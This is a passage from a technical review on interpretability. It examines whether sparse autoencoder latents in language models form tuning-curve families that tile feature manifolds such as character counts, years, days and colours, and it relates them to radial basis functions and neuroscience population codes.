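Bhalla and colleagues looked for tuning curves in SAEs of five designs, all trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1-8B with 500 million tokens of text. For each SAE, they plotted the ten leading latents against the year in their test sentences. Many curves were smooth and localized, and several latents often covered the same range. Most of the SAEs also had latents that tracked the year's last digit, peaking every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

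A latent for a decade and a latent for a last digit together identify a single year. Twenty decade latents and ten digit latents could label 200 years, whereas one latent per year would take 200. This scheme needs fewer latents because it splits the year into two parts, as written numerals do, and not because broadly tuned neighbours overlap, as in coarse coding. The weighted mean can't be used to read the year from these digit latents, because a latent that peaks in 1917, 1927 and 1937 has no single preferred value to use in the formula. Maximum likelihood would still work, since it uses the whole curve.

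Tokenization may explain part of this pattern. Llama 3 splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so the last token of a four-digit year contains only its final digit. Bhalla and colleagues recorded activations at that token. A latent that peaks every ten years might therefore be responding to a particular final digit, such as 7, in any number. Plotting its activation against years can't show whether it responds to the year or just the digit.

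Bhalla and colleagues used 420 sentences that combined a day of the week with a time, and mapped receptive fields in the space around the resulting circle. They sampled points in the three directions of greatest variance, ran each point through the SAE, and coloured it by its most active latent. Different days had distinct regions, but the borders depended on the design of the SAE. TopK autoencoders divided the space by angle, while those with the standard sparsity penalty divided it along straight lines. The encoder therefore determines at least some of a receptive field's shape. The map records only the most active latent at each point, so it doesn't show how far the latents overlap.

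The results for colours were messier. Bhalla and colleagues gave the model about 900 hexadecimal colour codes and found that the activations lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as a second dimension. Plotted against hue, the latents show what they call *mixed selectivity*, neuroscientists' term for neurons that respond to combinations of variables. For example, a latent that responds to dark reds and pale greens would have two peaks in its hue curve, and the height of each would depend on how many dark and pale colours were in the sample. To describe it properly, we would have to plot its activation over hue and lightness together. They also found mixed selectivity for sentence length in 5,000 Wikipedia sentences, where many other properties of the text vary with length.

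### Repeating the count experiment in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats the line-break analysis on models from five open-weight families, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. For the three models with suitable public SAEs, T-Tech ranked the latents by between-bin variance. In Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, this revealed hill-shaped curves much like those in Haiku. One of the top Llama latents peaks about 62 characters into the line, and one of the top Gemma latents at about 69. The peaks of the top 20 latents span almost the whole line in all three models, but the curves in GPT-2 are less clean and cluster near the edges of the range.

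Some results differ from those in Haiku. T-Tech reports how well a linear regression predicts the count in seven open models. The highest $R^2$ in each model was between 0.36 and 0.87, compared with 0.985 in Haiku. The best layer ranged from 3 to 18, whereas the Haiku figure comes from layer 1. The curve also seems simpler in the open models. Three principal components account for at least 94% of the variance among the averages in every model except GPT-2, whereas in Haiku it takes six to reach 95%. In Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the averages make about one full turn over the length of the line.

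These differences are hard to interpret because every line is 150 characters long. The number of characters remaining is therefore roughly 150 minus the count, so a latent that peaks 62 characters into the line also peaks about 88 characters before its end. Gurnee and colleagues could separate the two quantities by varying the line width, and in Haiku the latents for characters remaining appear later in the network than those for the count. If the open models are similar, T-Tech's regression may have picked up both quantities, which could partly explain why its best layers come later. T-Tech reports where the curves peak but not how wide they are, so it doesn't test the widening.

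GPT-2's poor results may reflect what the model has learned, since GPT-2 models predict only 12% to 20% of line breaks correctly, against 78% for Gemma-2-9B. Size does not explain the gap, because the largest GPT-2 does far worse than a smaller Pythia model, which reaches 64%. T-Tech suspects differences in training data. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines in synthetic text and found that a one-dimensional curve for the character count emerged just as the predictions became accurate. However, accurate prediction does not always come with tidy geometry. The Gemma-3 models predict between 64% and 75% of line breaks correctly, yet the best $R^2$ for Gemma-3-4B is only 0.49.

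### Brackets, indentation, tables and numbers

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) asked whether the Haiku findings extend to other ordered variables. They studied bracket nesting depth, Python indentation, positions in markdown tables, and the order of magnitude of numbers in web text. They used Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, but could look for latents only in the Gemma models because no trained SAEs existed for Qwen3-4B.

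For each variable, they took the 20 latents with the largest between-value variance, leaving out any active on fewer than 5% of tokens. They call a latent *selective* if the peak of its tuning curve is more than three times the curve's mean, and *monotonic* if the curve only rises or only falls, within some tolerance. The table gives their counts at the layer with the most selective latents. We added the third column, which shows the fraction of a latent's summed tuning curve that must be at a single value for the latent to count as selective, assuming the mean weights every value equally.

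| Variable | Values | Share needed at the peak | Selective / monotonic of 20, Gemma-2-2B | Selective / monotonic of 20, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 27% | 15 / 4 | 9 / 5 |
| Indentation | 0–5 | 50% | 7 / 4 | 8 / 4 |
| Table row | 0–14 | 20% | 8 / 2 | 10 / 1 |
| Order of magnitude | 0–8 | 33% | 12 / 0 | 10 / 0 |

The threshold is much stricter for indentation than for table rows, so the counts are not comparable across variables. The threshold can also exclude latents with clear tuning curves. In the earlier invented temperature example, latent B has a clear hump over the middle of the range, but its peak is only 2.8 times its mean, so it would count as neither selective nor monotonic.

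Bassi and Tomar regard bracket depth as the cleanest case of tiling. Their three example latents are a sharp detector for depth 0, a latent that rises steadily with depth, and one that peaks at the maximum depth. The first and last respond at the ends of the range, and the second isn't limited to any part of it. In Gemma-2-2B, the average vectors for depths 2 to 10 are also nearly identical, and only depth 0 stands apart, so one principal component would capture most of the variance even if the deeper levels followed no order. Bassi and Tomar's depth classifier scored at least 99% on its training data but only 53–57% on new data, which they attribute to shortcuts based on particular bracket characters. We therefore don't think bracket depth is good evidence for a family like the one in Haiku.

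For indentation and table rows, the latents mostly responded to the first value (no indentation or row 0) and distinguished later positions less well. In Gemma-2-2B, some latents appeared in the top 20 for several variables, and all of these mainly detected zero. Bassi and Tomar conclude that these latents mark the beginning of a structure and do not encode position in general.

Tiling failed most clearly for order of magnitude. Between 6 and 12 of the top 20 latents were selective, depending on the model and layer, but their curves were erratic and none was monotonic. The erratic shapes are stronger evidence against tiling than the lack of monotonic latents, since a family of bump-shaped curves needs few or no monotonic ones. However, all numbers from 1,000 to 9,999 fell into one bin, which is too coarse to reveal a family of latents for years like the one in Llama.

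Bassi and Tomar tentatively propose that clean one-dimensional curves arise when the model can read a variable off the current token, and that variables that depend on wider context or on meaning produce messier representations. The Haiku results count against this. The character count has the clearest family of all, but it depends on every token since the last line break, as Bassi and Tomar acknowledge. Bracket depth also depends on earlier brackets, so it is an awkward example of a variable that the current token determines.

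They also tested whether the main directions of each curve hold the information about the variable. In Gemma-2-2B, they replaced a token's position along the top three directions with that of a token at a different indentation level. Their classifier's accuracy fell from 93% to 43%, while the same swap along random directions had almost no effect. The classifier relies on these directions, but the test doesn't show whether the model does.

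Some latents track a quantity without being selective. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that are active on a large share of tokens and identified one class that tracks position. Dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. With a ReLU, such a pair can represent a coordinate that takes both signs, because one latent's activation grows as the coordinate rises above zero and the other's grows as it falls below. Their tuning curves would be two ramps with no bump. Sun and colleagues conclude that dense latents often reflect real structure in the model. A catalogue limited to narrow bumps would therefore miss part of how dictionaries represent position.

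### Finding a family when the variable is unknown

Between-bin variance works only if we already know which variable to bin by. Bhalla and colleagues also group latents without any labels, using the *Ising model*. Physicists devised it to describe magnets, and neuroscientists later used it for the joint activity of neurons. The method ignores how strongly a latent is active. It sets $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ is on and $s_i = -1$ if it is off, and gives each pattern of on and off latents the probability

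$$p(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ describes the relationship between two latents once we know the state of all the others, and this becomes clearer if we look at one latent at a time. With the rest held fixed, the log odds that latent $i$ is on are

$$\log\frac{P(s_i=1)}{P(s_i=-1)} = 2\Big(h_i + \sum_{j\neq i} J_{ij}s_j\Big)$$

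When latent $j$ switches from off to on, these log odds change by $4J_{ij}$. A coupling of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and −0.5 divides them by the same factor. If the coupling is zero, latent $j$ adds no information about latent $i$ beyond what the other latents provide. Two latents that occur together only because both accompany a third would have a coupling near zero, although their raw correlation could be high.

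Two latents with a positive coupling tend to be active together, as they would if a small fixed group described the whole curve. Two latents with a negative coupling tend to exclude each other, as they would if each covered its own stretch of the curve. For example, a sentence that reports a single temperature might activate a latent for frost or a latent for heat, but not both. Bhalla and colleagues group latents by the absolute size of their couplings, since either sign can indicate a shared variable. The groups they found in Llama contain couplings of both signs.

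The proportionality constant in the formula is a sum over every possible pattern, which is impossible to compute for thousands of latents. Bhalla and colleagues avoid computing it by choosing the couplings that best predict each latent from all the others, with a penalty against unnecessary couplings. They then divide the latents into groups with a standard algorithm for finding communities in networks. They check whether a few principal components account for most of each group's activity, as expected if the group describes a low-dimensional shape.

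Exclusion between rare latents takes a lot of data to detect. Two unrelated latents that are each active on one input in a hundred will coincide about 100 times in a million inputs, so a pair that never coincides is clearly exclusive. If each is active on one input in a thousand, only about one coincidence is expected, so seeing none is weak evidence of exclusion.

Bhalla and colleagues tried the method on synthetic data built from 48 known shapes, and the couplings grouped the latents by shape. The groups were clearest when the SAE used a moderate number of latents per input. In a 32,768-latent SAE for Llama, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, which they had already identified from labelled data. It also found a new group that appears to follow the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. No labelled data had pointed to that variable,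 so identifying it depends on their interpretation of the group.

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity for grouping latents, using nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (the probability that one latent is active given that another is) clearly separated the three variables. Similarity between decoder directions, an obvious alternative, failed to separate them, as did the correlation between activation strengths.

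Decoder similarity can fail to group latents from the same family, and the geometry of a circle helps to explain why. If the decoder directions for the seven days are evenly spaced around a flat circle, Wednesday's has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with Thursday's, −0.22 with Friday's and −0.90 with Saturday's. In Haiku, the similarity between the decoder directions of the ten count latents falls below zero with distance and then becomes positive again, an effect called ringing. Because latents from the same family can be similar, almost unrelated or nearly opposite, no single similarity cutoff would group them correctly.

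However, nine latents are too few to settle the matter, and clustering decoder directions can work, since Engels and colleagues found their circles for days and months that way. The comparison also doesn't show that the Ising model is worth the extra work over conditional co-activation, though that simpler measure is near zero both for latents that exclude each other and for rare, unrelated latents. Bhalla and colleagues themselves describe grouping latents after training as a workaround that is unreliable when many latents have mixed selectivity.

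### Why labels for single latents mislead

Researchers often interpret a latent by reading the passages on which it is most active, or by having a language model write a short description from them. T-Tech compared such descriptions with the tuning curves of its position latents. The descriptions often sounded plausible but matched the curves only in part, and many missed the latent's role in tracking position. This isn't surprising, since a reader can't tell from the words of a passage that a token is 62 characters into its line. Passages chosen for high activation also come from around the peak of the curve, so they show little of its slopes or its overlap with other latents.

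People have the same difficulty. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand line breaking without latents, by training regressions and altering activations, and made little progress. They didn't yet know that they had to separate the width of the text from the current count, or that the model represents the width only on line-break tokens. The crosscoder gave them a starting point, but at first they saw dozens of latents that were "vaguely about newlines and linebroken text" and could not tell them apart by reading examples. The differences became clear only when they measured the latents on text whose line widths they controlled.

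One family of latents in Haiku responds to how many characters were left when a line ended early. This count helps predict the next word, because if a line stopped 8 characters short of the limit, the next word was probably too long to fit. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a reader who skims examples might dismiss these as generic line-break latents.

An accurate label can also leave out the variable. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of the Llama work by Bhalla and colleagues, gives the labels of two latents from the temperature family, "Cold weather and its effects" and "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". Each label describes its own end of the range fairly well. But someone who read them in a list of thousands would see two separate topics, with no sign that the latents belong to one scale or that other latents cover the temperatures in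 between.

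## Are these latents radial basis functions?

Families of overlapping bumps are a standard tool for approximating functions. A function is *radial* if its value depends only on the distance from a centre, and a *radial basis function (RBF) network* is a weighted sum of such functions:

$$g(\mathbf{x}) \approx \sum_i c_i\, h\big(\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{t}_i\|\big)$$

The vectors $\mathbf{t}_i$ are the centres, the numbers $c_i$ are the weights, and $h$ is the shape of the bump, usually a Gaussian. Broomhead and Lowe formulated these networks in 1988. If a family of tuned latents worked like one, its bumps would not only indicate a value but also let later layers compute almost any function of the variable by taking a suitably weighted sum of them.

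### What a set of bumps can compute

With enough bumps, a weighted sum can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a bounded range. Suppose the triangular tuning curves from the earlier decoding examples have centres at 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95, a half-width of 10, and weights equal to the target function's values at those centres. The sum then joins those values with straight lines. If the target is $s^2$, the sum at 50 is 2,525 instead of 2,500. Halving both the spacing and the half-width reduces the largest error from 25 to 6.25. Each weight affects the result only near its own centre, and finding the best weights for a fixed set of bumps is an ordinary linear regression.

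Poggio (1990), in *A Theory of How the Brain Might Work*, proposed that the brain approximates functions using modules that are a generalised form of RBF network. The theory, which he called "quite speculative", predicts a population code that extends the principle of a look-up table.

To reach for something it sees, an animal has to combine the target's position on the retina with the position of its eyes. In *Spatial Transformations in the Parietal Cortex Using Basis Functions*, Pouget and Sejnowski (1997) modelled the response of each parietal neuron as a Gaussian function of retinal position multiplied by an S-shaped function of eye position. They simulated 121 such units, one for every combination of 11 retinal positions and 11 eye positions. One weighted sum of the units gave a bump-shaped response to the target's location relative to the head, and another did the same for its location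 on the retina. Both were within 3% of the intended values on average. Once the basis functions exist, as Pouget and Sejnowski put it, any nonlinear function is "only one linear combination away". The units are not strictly radial, because an S-shaped function does not fall again after it rises, but they serve the same purpose. The number of units needed grows quickly with the number of variables, and a third variable with 11 positions would raise it to 1,331.

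The functions that weighted sums of a set of curves can produce are called the *span* of the curves. Westover, Eliasmith and Anderson (2002), in *Linearly decodable functions from neural population codes*, asked which functions in the span survive noise. They used the overlap between each pair of tuning curves to re-express the population's activity as a list of independent functions, ordered from strongest to weakest. Noise destroys the weakest functions first. For neurons whose activity rises steadily and then levels off, the strong functions resembled low-order polynomials, and a weighted sum recovered the encoded value itself well. Neurons with Gaussian tuning were worse for recovering the value but better for localized functions, such as a response to one narrow range. A family of bumps is therefore most useful to a network that has to treat particular ranges differently.

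### When a ReLU latent is radial

A latent does not explicitly compute a distance. Its encoder computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)$, where $b$ now includes all the offsets. Maruyama, Girosi and Poggio (1992), in *A Connection between GRBF and MLP*, showed that the two kinds of function coincide when all inputs have the same length. The starting point is the squared distance between the input and the encoder direction:

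$$\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{w}\|^2 = \|\mathbf{x}\|^2+\|\mathbf{w}\|^2-2\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$$

If every input has length $R$, the only term on the right that varies is $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$. Solving for it gives

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\rho^2-\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{w}\|^2\big), \qquad \rho^2 = R^2+\|\mathbf{w}\|^2+2b$$

The latent is then a radial function centred at $\mathbf{w}$. Its activation falls with the square of the distance from $\mathbf{w}$ and reaches zero at distance $\rho$. Maruyama and colleagues conclude that the weights of such a unit act as a template for the inputs it responds to. The centre isn't unique, because any other point on the same ray would work equally well with a different $\rho$.

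On a circle of radius $R$ this radial function is the truncated cosine from the days-of-the-week example. If $\mathbf{w}$ lies in the plane of the circle, the activation is $R\|\mathbf{w}\|$ times the one in that example, with $c=-b/(R\|\mathbf{w}\|)$. For $c$ between −1 and 1, the half-width of the bump is

$$\alpha=\arccos\left(\frac{-b}{R\,\|\mathbf{w}\|}\right)$$

With a unit circle, an encoder of length one and $b=-0.966$, the half-width is 15 degrees. This narrow bump peaks at only $1-0.966=0.034$. Raising the peak to 1 with the same half-width would require making both the encoder and its offset about 29 times as large.

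A radial function can be broad. With $b=0$ the latent is active on half the circle, and with a positive $b$ on more than half. Maruyama and colleagues found a similar condition for units with an S-shaped activation function, which closely resemble Gaussians only if their offset is negative enough. The networks they trained did not always meet this condition.

Distance in activation space also doesn't always increase with distance along the variable. On a circle, the two increase together up to the opposite side. But in Claude 3.5 Haiku, ringing can make the vectors for two distant character counts more similar than those for two closer counts. A latent whose threshold is too low would respond to its preferred count and again, more weakly, to counts much further along the line. Its tuning curve would have several humps even though the latent is radial in activation space. A higher threshold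 removes the extra humps.

### What happens when the length varies

The equivalence fails if activation vectors differ in length. For the latent with a half-width of 15 degrees, lengthening the vectors by 10% increases the half-width to $\arccos(0.966/1.1)$, or about 29 degrees, and shortening them by 5% stops it responding at any angle. Broad latents are much less sensitive to length. The same 10% increase adds only 3 degrees to a half-width of 60 degrees. Across all vector lengths, a latent responds to a half-space, as Hindupur and colleagues showed, and a half-space has no centre.

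The relevant length is that of the part of the vector that represents the variable. This length stays fairly steady along the average curve in Haiku, but it can differ between two tokens with the same count. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the length of a token's projection onto the character-count subspace as the model's confidence in its estimate. If they are right, a ReLU latent has a wider receptive field on tokens where the model is more confident, so a measured tuning curve averages over receptive fields of different widths.

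Hindupur and colleagues tested the consequences on synthetic two-dimensional data, in which clusters at different distances from the origin represented concepts. A straight line could separate the outer clusters from the rest but could not isolate the inner ones. They measured how well single latents detected each cluster using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on an outer cluster but never more than 0.5 on an inner one.

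Their proposed alternative, SpaDE, is closer to a true RBF network. Each of its latents has a prototype, a point in activation space, and the encoder computes the squared distance from the input to every prototype. It converts these distances into nonnegative activations that sum to 1, most of them zero. The best SpaDE latents scored 1 on both clusters. Distance-based encoders can therefore be local whatever the length of the vectors. The families in Haiku and Llama come from encoders without this property, so they are approximately radial only where the relevant length is nearly constant.

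### Thresholds and competition

On a circle of constant radius, a JumpReLU latent is still radial, but its tuning curve jumps at each edge because the latent outputs its full pre-activation once that exceeds the threshold. With an encoder of length one, no offset and a threshold of 0.966, the activation jumps from 0 to 0.966 at 15 degrees from the centre and rises only to 1 at the peak. The latent is almost an on-off unit, like those in Hinton's coarse codes. In a measured tuning curve, the jumps may look like slopes because the edge falls at slightly different values in different sentences and averaging smooths it.

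For a TopK latent, the edges depend on the other latents. Suppose 24 encoder directions of length one lie 15 degrees apart on the circle, there are no offsets, and the autoencoder keeps the two largest activations. These always belong to the directions on either side of the input, so each latent is active up to 15 degrees from its own direction. Doubling the number of latents would halve this width without changing the latent itself. Stretching the vectors does not change the width, because it multiplies all the activations by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

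The table compares the three designs on a unit circle, with the settings given above.

| Encoder | Activation at the peak | Activation just inside the edge | Half-width | Half-width with vectors 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.034 | 0 | 15° | 29° |
| JumpReLU | 1 | 0.966 | 15° | 29° |
| TopK | 1 | 0.966 | 15° | 15° |

In a real TopK dictionary, latents for unrelated concepts share the same $k$ places. A passage with many other active concepts may leave room for only one latent from the family, while a passage with fewer may leave room for four. The same latent would then have a narrow tuning curve in the first passage and a wide one in the second, so its activation is not a function of distance from a centre alone, even when all vectors have the same length.

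### Rebuilding the curve from its neighbours

The decoder has to turn the activations back into a point on the manifold, and this places its own demands on the shape of the tuning curves. Suppose that $N$ decoder directions of length one lie at equal distances around a unit circle, separated by the angle $\Delta=360°/N$. Take a point $\mathbf{x}$ that is $\theta$ past the direction $\mathbf{d}_1$, on the way to its neighbour $\mathbf{d}_2$. For $N$ of 3 or more, two activations $a_1$ and $a_2$ rebuild it exactly:

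$$\mathbf{x}=a_1\mathbf{d}_1+a_2\mathbf{d}_2$$

To find $a_1$, compare the two sides at right angles to $\mathbf{d}_2$, where the second term vanishes. The point $\mathbf{x}$ has the component $\sin(\Delta-\theta)$ in that direction, and $\mathbf{d}_1$ has $\sin\Delta$. The same comparison at right angles to $\mathbf{d}_1$ gives $a_2$:

$$a_1=\frac{\sin(\Delta-\theta)}{\sin\Delta}, \qquad a_2=\frac{\sin\theta}{\sin\Delta}$$

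At a decoder direction one latent has an activation of 1 and the other is silent. Halfway between two directions both activations are equal, and their sum is

$$\frac{2\sin(\Delta/2)}{\sin\Delta}=\frac{1}{\cos(\Delta/2)}$$

This is about 1.41 for $N=4$ and 1.009 for $N=24$. The reconstruction is exact in both cases, so extra latents only reduce the total activation, which the standard sparsity penalty is proportional to. This reduction may or may not lead a trained dictionary to tile a toy circle.

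The ideal activation of one latent is 1 at its own direction on the circle and falls to zero at the next direction on either side. For $N=24$ this curve is very nearly a triangle, with a corner at the top that a single ReLU encoder cannot produce. On a smooth curve, $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$ changes smoothly with the value, and ReLU adds a corner only where it cuts the result off at zero, so the resulting truncated cosine has a rounded peak. The one exception on the circle is $N=4$, where the ideal curve is $\cos\theta$ and four ReLU latents without offsets reconstruct the circle perfectly.

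When $N=24$ and each latent is a truncated cosine with a half-width of 15 degrees and a height of 1, two neighbours each have an activation of 0.75 at the midpoint between them, where the ideal is 0.50. The reconstruction there is 49% too long, though its direction is exactly right. Elsewhere the direction is off by about 1 degree at most. The reconstructions therefore form a ring that bulges between neighbouring decoder directions. Rescaling all the latents cannot remove the bulges, but widening the curves so that they overlap more reduces them. With half-widths of 30 degrees, three or four latents are active at a time and the length varies by only 9% around the ring. Reconstruction error in an autoencoder with ReLU encoders thus favours broad, overlapping curves for a reason unrelated to coarse coding, although the sparsity penalty may limit how broad they become.

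Latents with cliffs do worse, at least with the settings in the table. Two TopK neighbours have activations between 0.966 and 1 throughout the 15 degrees between them. As the input moves from 0 to 15 degrees, the direction of their sum moves only from 7.4 to 7.6 degrees. The pair identifies the segment but loses nearly all information about the position inside it. A trained encoder can avoid this with longer weight vectors and negative offsets, which make the activations slope more steeply before the cut.

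The reconstruction of Haiku's character count shows some of the same behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues report that neighbouring activations follow a sinusoidal pattern, as they would on the circle. They compare the rebuilt curve to a spline, which approximates a smooth curve by joining short pieces. The rebuilt curve has mild kinks near the decoder directions, which the geometry may explain. Two active latents can only produce points in the plane of their decoder directions. On a flat circle all these planes are the same, but Haiku's curve bends through six dimensions, so the plane changes when one latent switches off and another switches on. If the receptive fields are about as wide as the spacing, this happens near a decoder direction. The published curve is an average over many tokens, which would soften the kinks, so their mildness doesn't show that single-token reconstructions are smooth.

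### Whose nonlinearity is it?

Tuned latents can therefore resemble radial basis functions closely, given vectors of steady length. The main objection to treating the language model as an RBF network concerns where the bumps exist. *Biologically-Based Computation*, which describes a framework for building models of neural circuits, writes a neuron's tuning curve as

$$a_i(\mathbf{x})=G\big[\alpha_i\,\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}+\beta_i\big]$$

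where $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the neuron's preferred direction, $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are a gain and an offset, and $G$ converts input current into a firing rate. With a ReLU for $G$, this is the formula for a latent's activation. The difference is that $G$ describes something the neuron does, and other neurons receive the resulting spikes. A latent's ReLU belongs to the dictionary. The next layer of the language model receives $\mathbf{x}$ and never receives $f_i(\mathbf{x})$.

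This matters because of the span. A layer that reads $\mathbf{x}$ linearly can only form weighted sums of its coordinates. On a flat circle, every such readout has the form

$$A\cos(\varphi-\varphi_0)+C$$

which is a single broad wave around the whole circle. For the seven days of the week, a readout that equals 1 on Wednesday and averages zero over the week still equals 0.62 on Tuesday and Thursday. A ReLU latent with a high enough threshold responds on Wednesday alone. The dictionary can produce that function from the same vector because it applies a nonlinearity that the linear readout lacks.

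In Haiku, ten latents describe a curve in a six-dimensional subspace. A linear readout along the direction $\mathbf{u}$ gives latent $i$ the weight $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$. If the decoder directions lie in the subspace, the six coordinates of $\mathbf{u}$ within it determine all ten weights. In an RBF network, the ten weights can vary independently. For instance, the fifth latent could have a weight of 1 and the others 0, but in general no direction $\mathbf{u}$ produces this combination. A linear readout therefore cannot produce every function that a weighted sum of the ten bumps can.

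The argument is less strict in practice because the six dimensions account for only 95% of the variance among the averages. A readout could in principle amplify the remaining 5% to form a sharper function. The analysis by Westover and colleagues suggests that noise limits this, because the functions a population expresses only weakly are the first to disappear in it.

Neuroscientists can also expect the shape of tuning curves to reflect what later neurons need. *How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations* treats sensory tuning curves as basis functions that drive downstream neurons, and argues that the required motor responses should partly determine their best shapes. A standard sparse autoencoder is trained without regard to how later layers use the variable, so its bumps would have the same centres and widths even if those layers used it completely differently.

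A language model also has its own nonlinearities, which let it compute functions outside the linear span. A neuron in a feedforward block applies an activation function to $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$, much as a latent does. By the result of Maruyama and colleagues, the neuron computes a radial function whenever its inputs have constant length, which the model's normalisation step roughly ensures. The softmax in an attention head, which converts scores into shares of attention, is another nonlinearity, and some heads in Haiku have tuned responses. A network could thus build its own radial basis functions from a smooth curve. Their centres and widths would depend on the network's weights, and the dictionary's training does not require its latents to match them.

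Transcoders differ from sparse autoencoders here because they have to reproduce the effect of a nonlinearity in the network. A sparse autoencoder needs a nonlinearity only because its code has to be sparse, since a linear map could otherwise rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from itself. Suppose the input to a feedforward block traces a flat circle for the days of the week, and the block adds a certain vector only on Wednesdays. No linear map from the circle can produce that output, so a transcoder has to create a localized response with its own ReLU, and this response stands in for one that the block really computes.

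Even then, the transcoder only has to match the block's total output. The block may produce its Wednesday vector with one neuron or with the combined activity of several hundred, and different sets of latents can add up to the same function. Tuned transcoder latents can also appear where the block does nothing local. If the block only rotates the circle, its output is another circle, and two neighbouring latents can rebuild each point with the same coefficients as before. The sparsity penalty would then favour tiling for the same reason as in an autoencoder. A researcher could separate the two cases by fitting a linear map from the block's input to its output along the manifold, then checking whether the tuned latents predict anything the map misses.

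## Would a sparse dictionary produce tuning curves whatever the network does?

If the decomposition method creates tuning curves, it should also create them in data that no network has computed. Researchers have tested this with circles, spheres and other simple shapes, and sparse dictionaries often cover them with localized latents. Whether they do, and how finely, depends on the dictionary's settings and on how much the vectors vary in length.

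### Tiles on a bare circle

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained ReLU autoencoders with the standard sparsity penalty on points from a circle of radius 1. As the number of latents increased from 4 to 8 to 24, each latent covered a shorter arc of the circle. The loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents.

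Extra latents reduce the loss only slightly. If the reconstruction is exact, the loss is $\lambda$ times the average total activation. That average depends on the angle between neighbouring decoder directions, and is 1.273 for 4 latents, 1.055 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. With $\lambda=0.1$, the value Michaud, Gorton and McGrath used for spheres, the loss would be 0.127, 0.105 and 0.101. These figures are idealised, since a ReLU encoder can't reconstruct the circle exactly with 8 or 24 latents. Still, a weak pressure seems to be enough to produce tiling when nothing opposes it.

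The autoencoders stopped tiling when Michaud, Gorton and McGrath sampled points whose distance from the origin ranged from 0.5 to 2. The loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, with both ReLU and JumpReLU encoders. They suggest that the latents then form a basis, with two latents for each axis because a latent can't be negative. In two dimensions, for example, four latents pointing right, up, left and down, with no offsets, reconstruct a point at any distance from the centre. The receptive fields of narrow ReLU latents change with the length of the vector, so tiles that fit one length fit others badly.

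Michaud, Gorton and McGrath think varying length is more realistic, because the intensity of a feature varies in real activations. If they are right, the sparsity penalty alone doesn't explain the tuned families in language models. But in their experiments the length is either fixed or varies over a fourfold range, and the range for a real variable may lie in between. They are also unsure how an autoencoder would treat a curve that ripples through many dimensions, as the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku does to some extent.

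Even the four-latent basis has tuning curves, since each latent is active on half the circle and peaks in the middle of that half. Humps in activation along a closed curve are therefore weak evidence of anything, and only the narrow ones need an explanation.

The width of the tuning curves may depend on competition for latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath model a dictionary that divides a fixed number of latents among many features. The $i$th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, common manifolds take up most of the latents and the dictionary misses rarer features. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features because a single common manifold took up so many of the latents. $\beta$ was about 0.05 on hollow spheres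 of six to eight dimensions, so a hundred times as many latents reduced the loss by only about 21%. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath estimate $\alpha$ at very roughly 0.5 to 0.7 from the activation frequencies of latents in Gemma-2-2B.

In this regime, tuning curves should get narrower as the dictionary grows, but the character-count family in Haiku had very similar receptive fields in crosscoders of three sizes. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath looked for closely packed decoder directions in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and found few. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. In the SAE they examined more closely, those neighbours were dead (they never activated). However, this check can only detect very fine tiling. Neighbouring directions have a similarity of 0.966 when 24 are evenly spaced around a flat circle, and only 0.62 when there are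 seven.

### Tiling without reconstruction

Tiling also follows from a principle that involves no reconstruction at all. Sengupta, Pehlevan and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold-tiling Localized Receptive Fields are Optimal in Similarity-preserving Neural Networks*, proposed it to explain why so many neurons have localized receptive fields. Their method, *non-negative similarity matching*, gives each input $\mathbf{x}_t$ a list of responses $\mathbf{y}_t$, one per unit. The responses can't be negative and the length of each list has an upper limit. In one version, the method chooses the responses that minimise

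$$-\sum_{t,t'}(\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{x}_{t'}-\alpha)\;\mathbf{y}_t\cdot\mathbf{y}_{t'}$$

where $\alpha$ is now a similarity threshold. Two inputs with a similarity above $\alpha$ lower the total if they activate the same units. Two inputs with a similarity below $\alpha$ raise it if they share any active unit, because the product of two non-negative lists is zero only when no unit is active in both.

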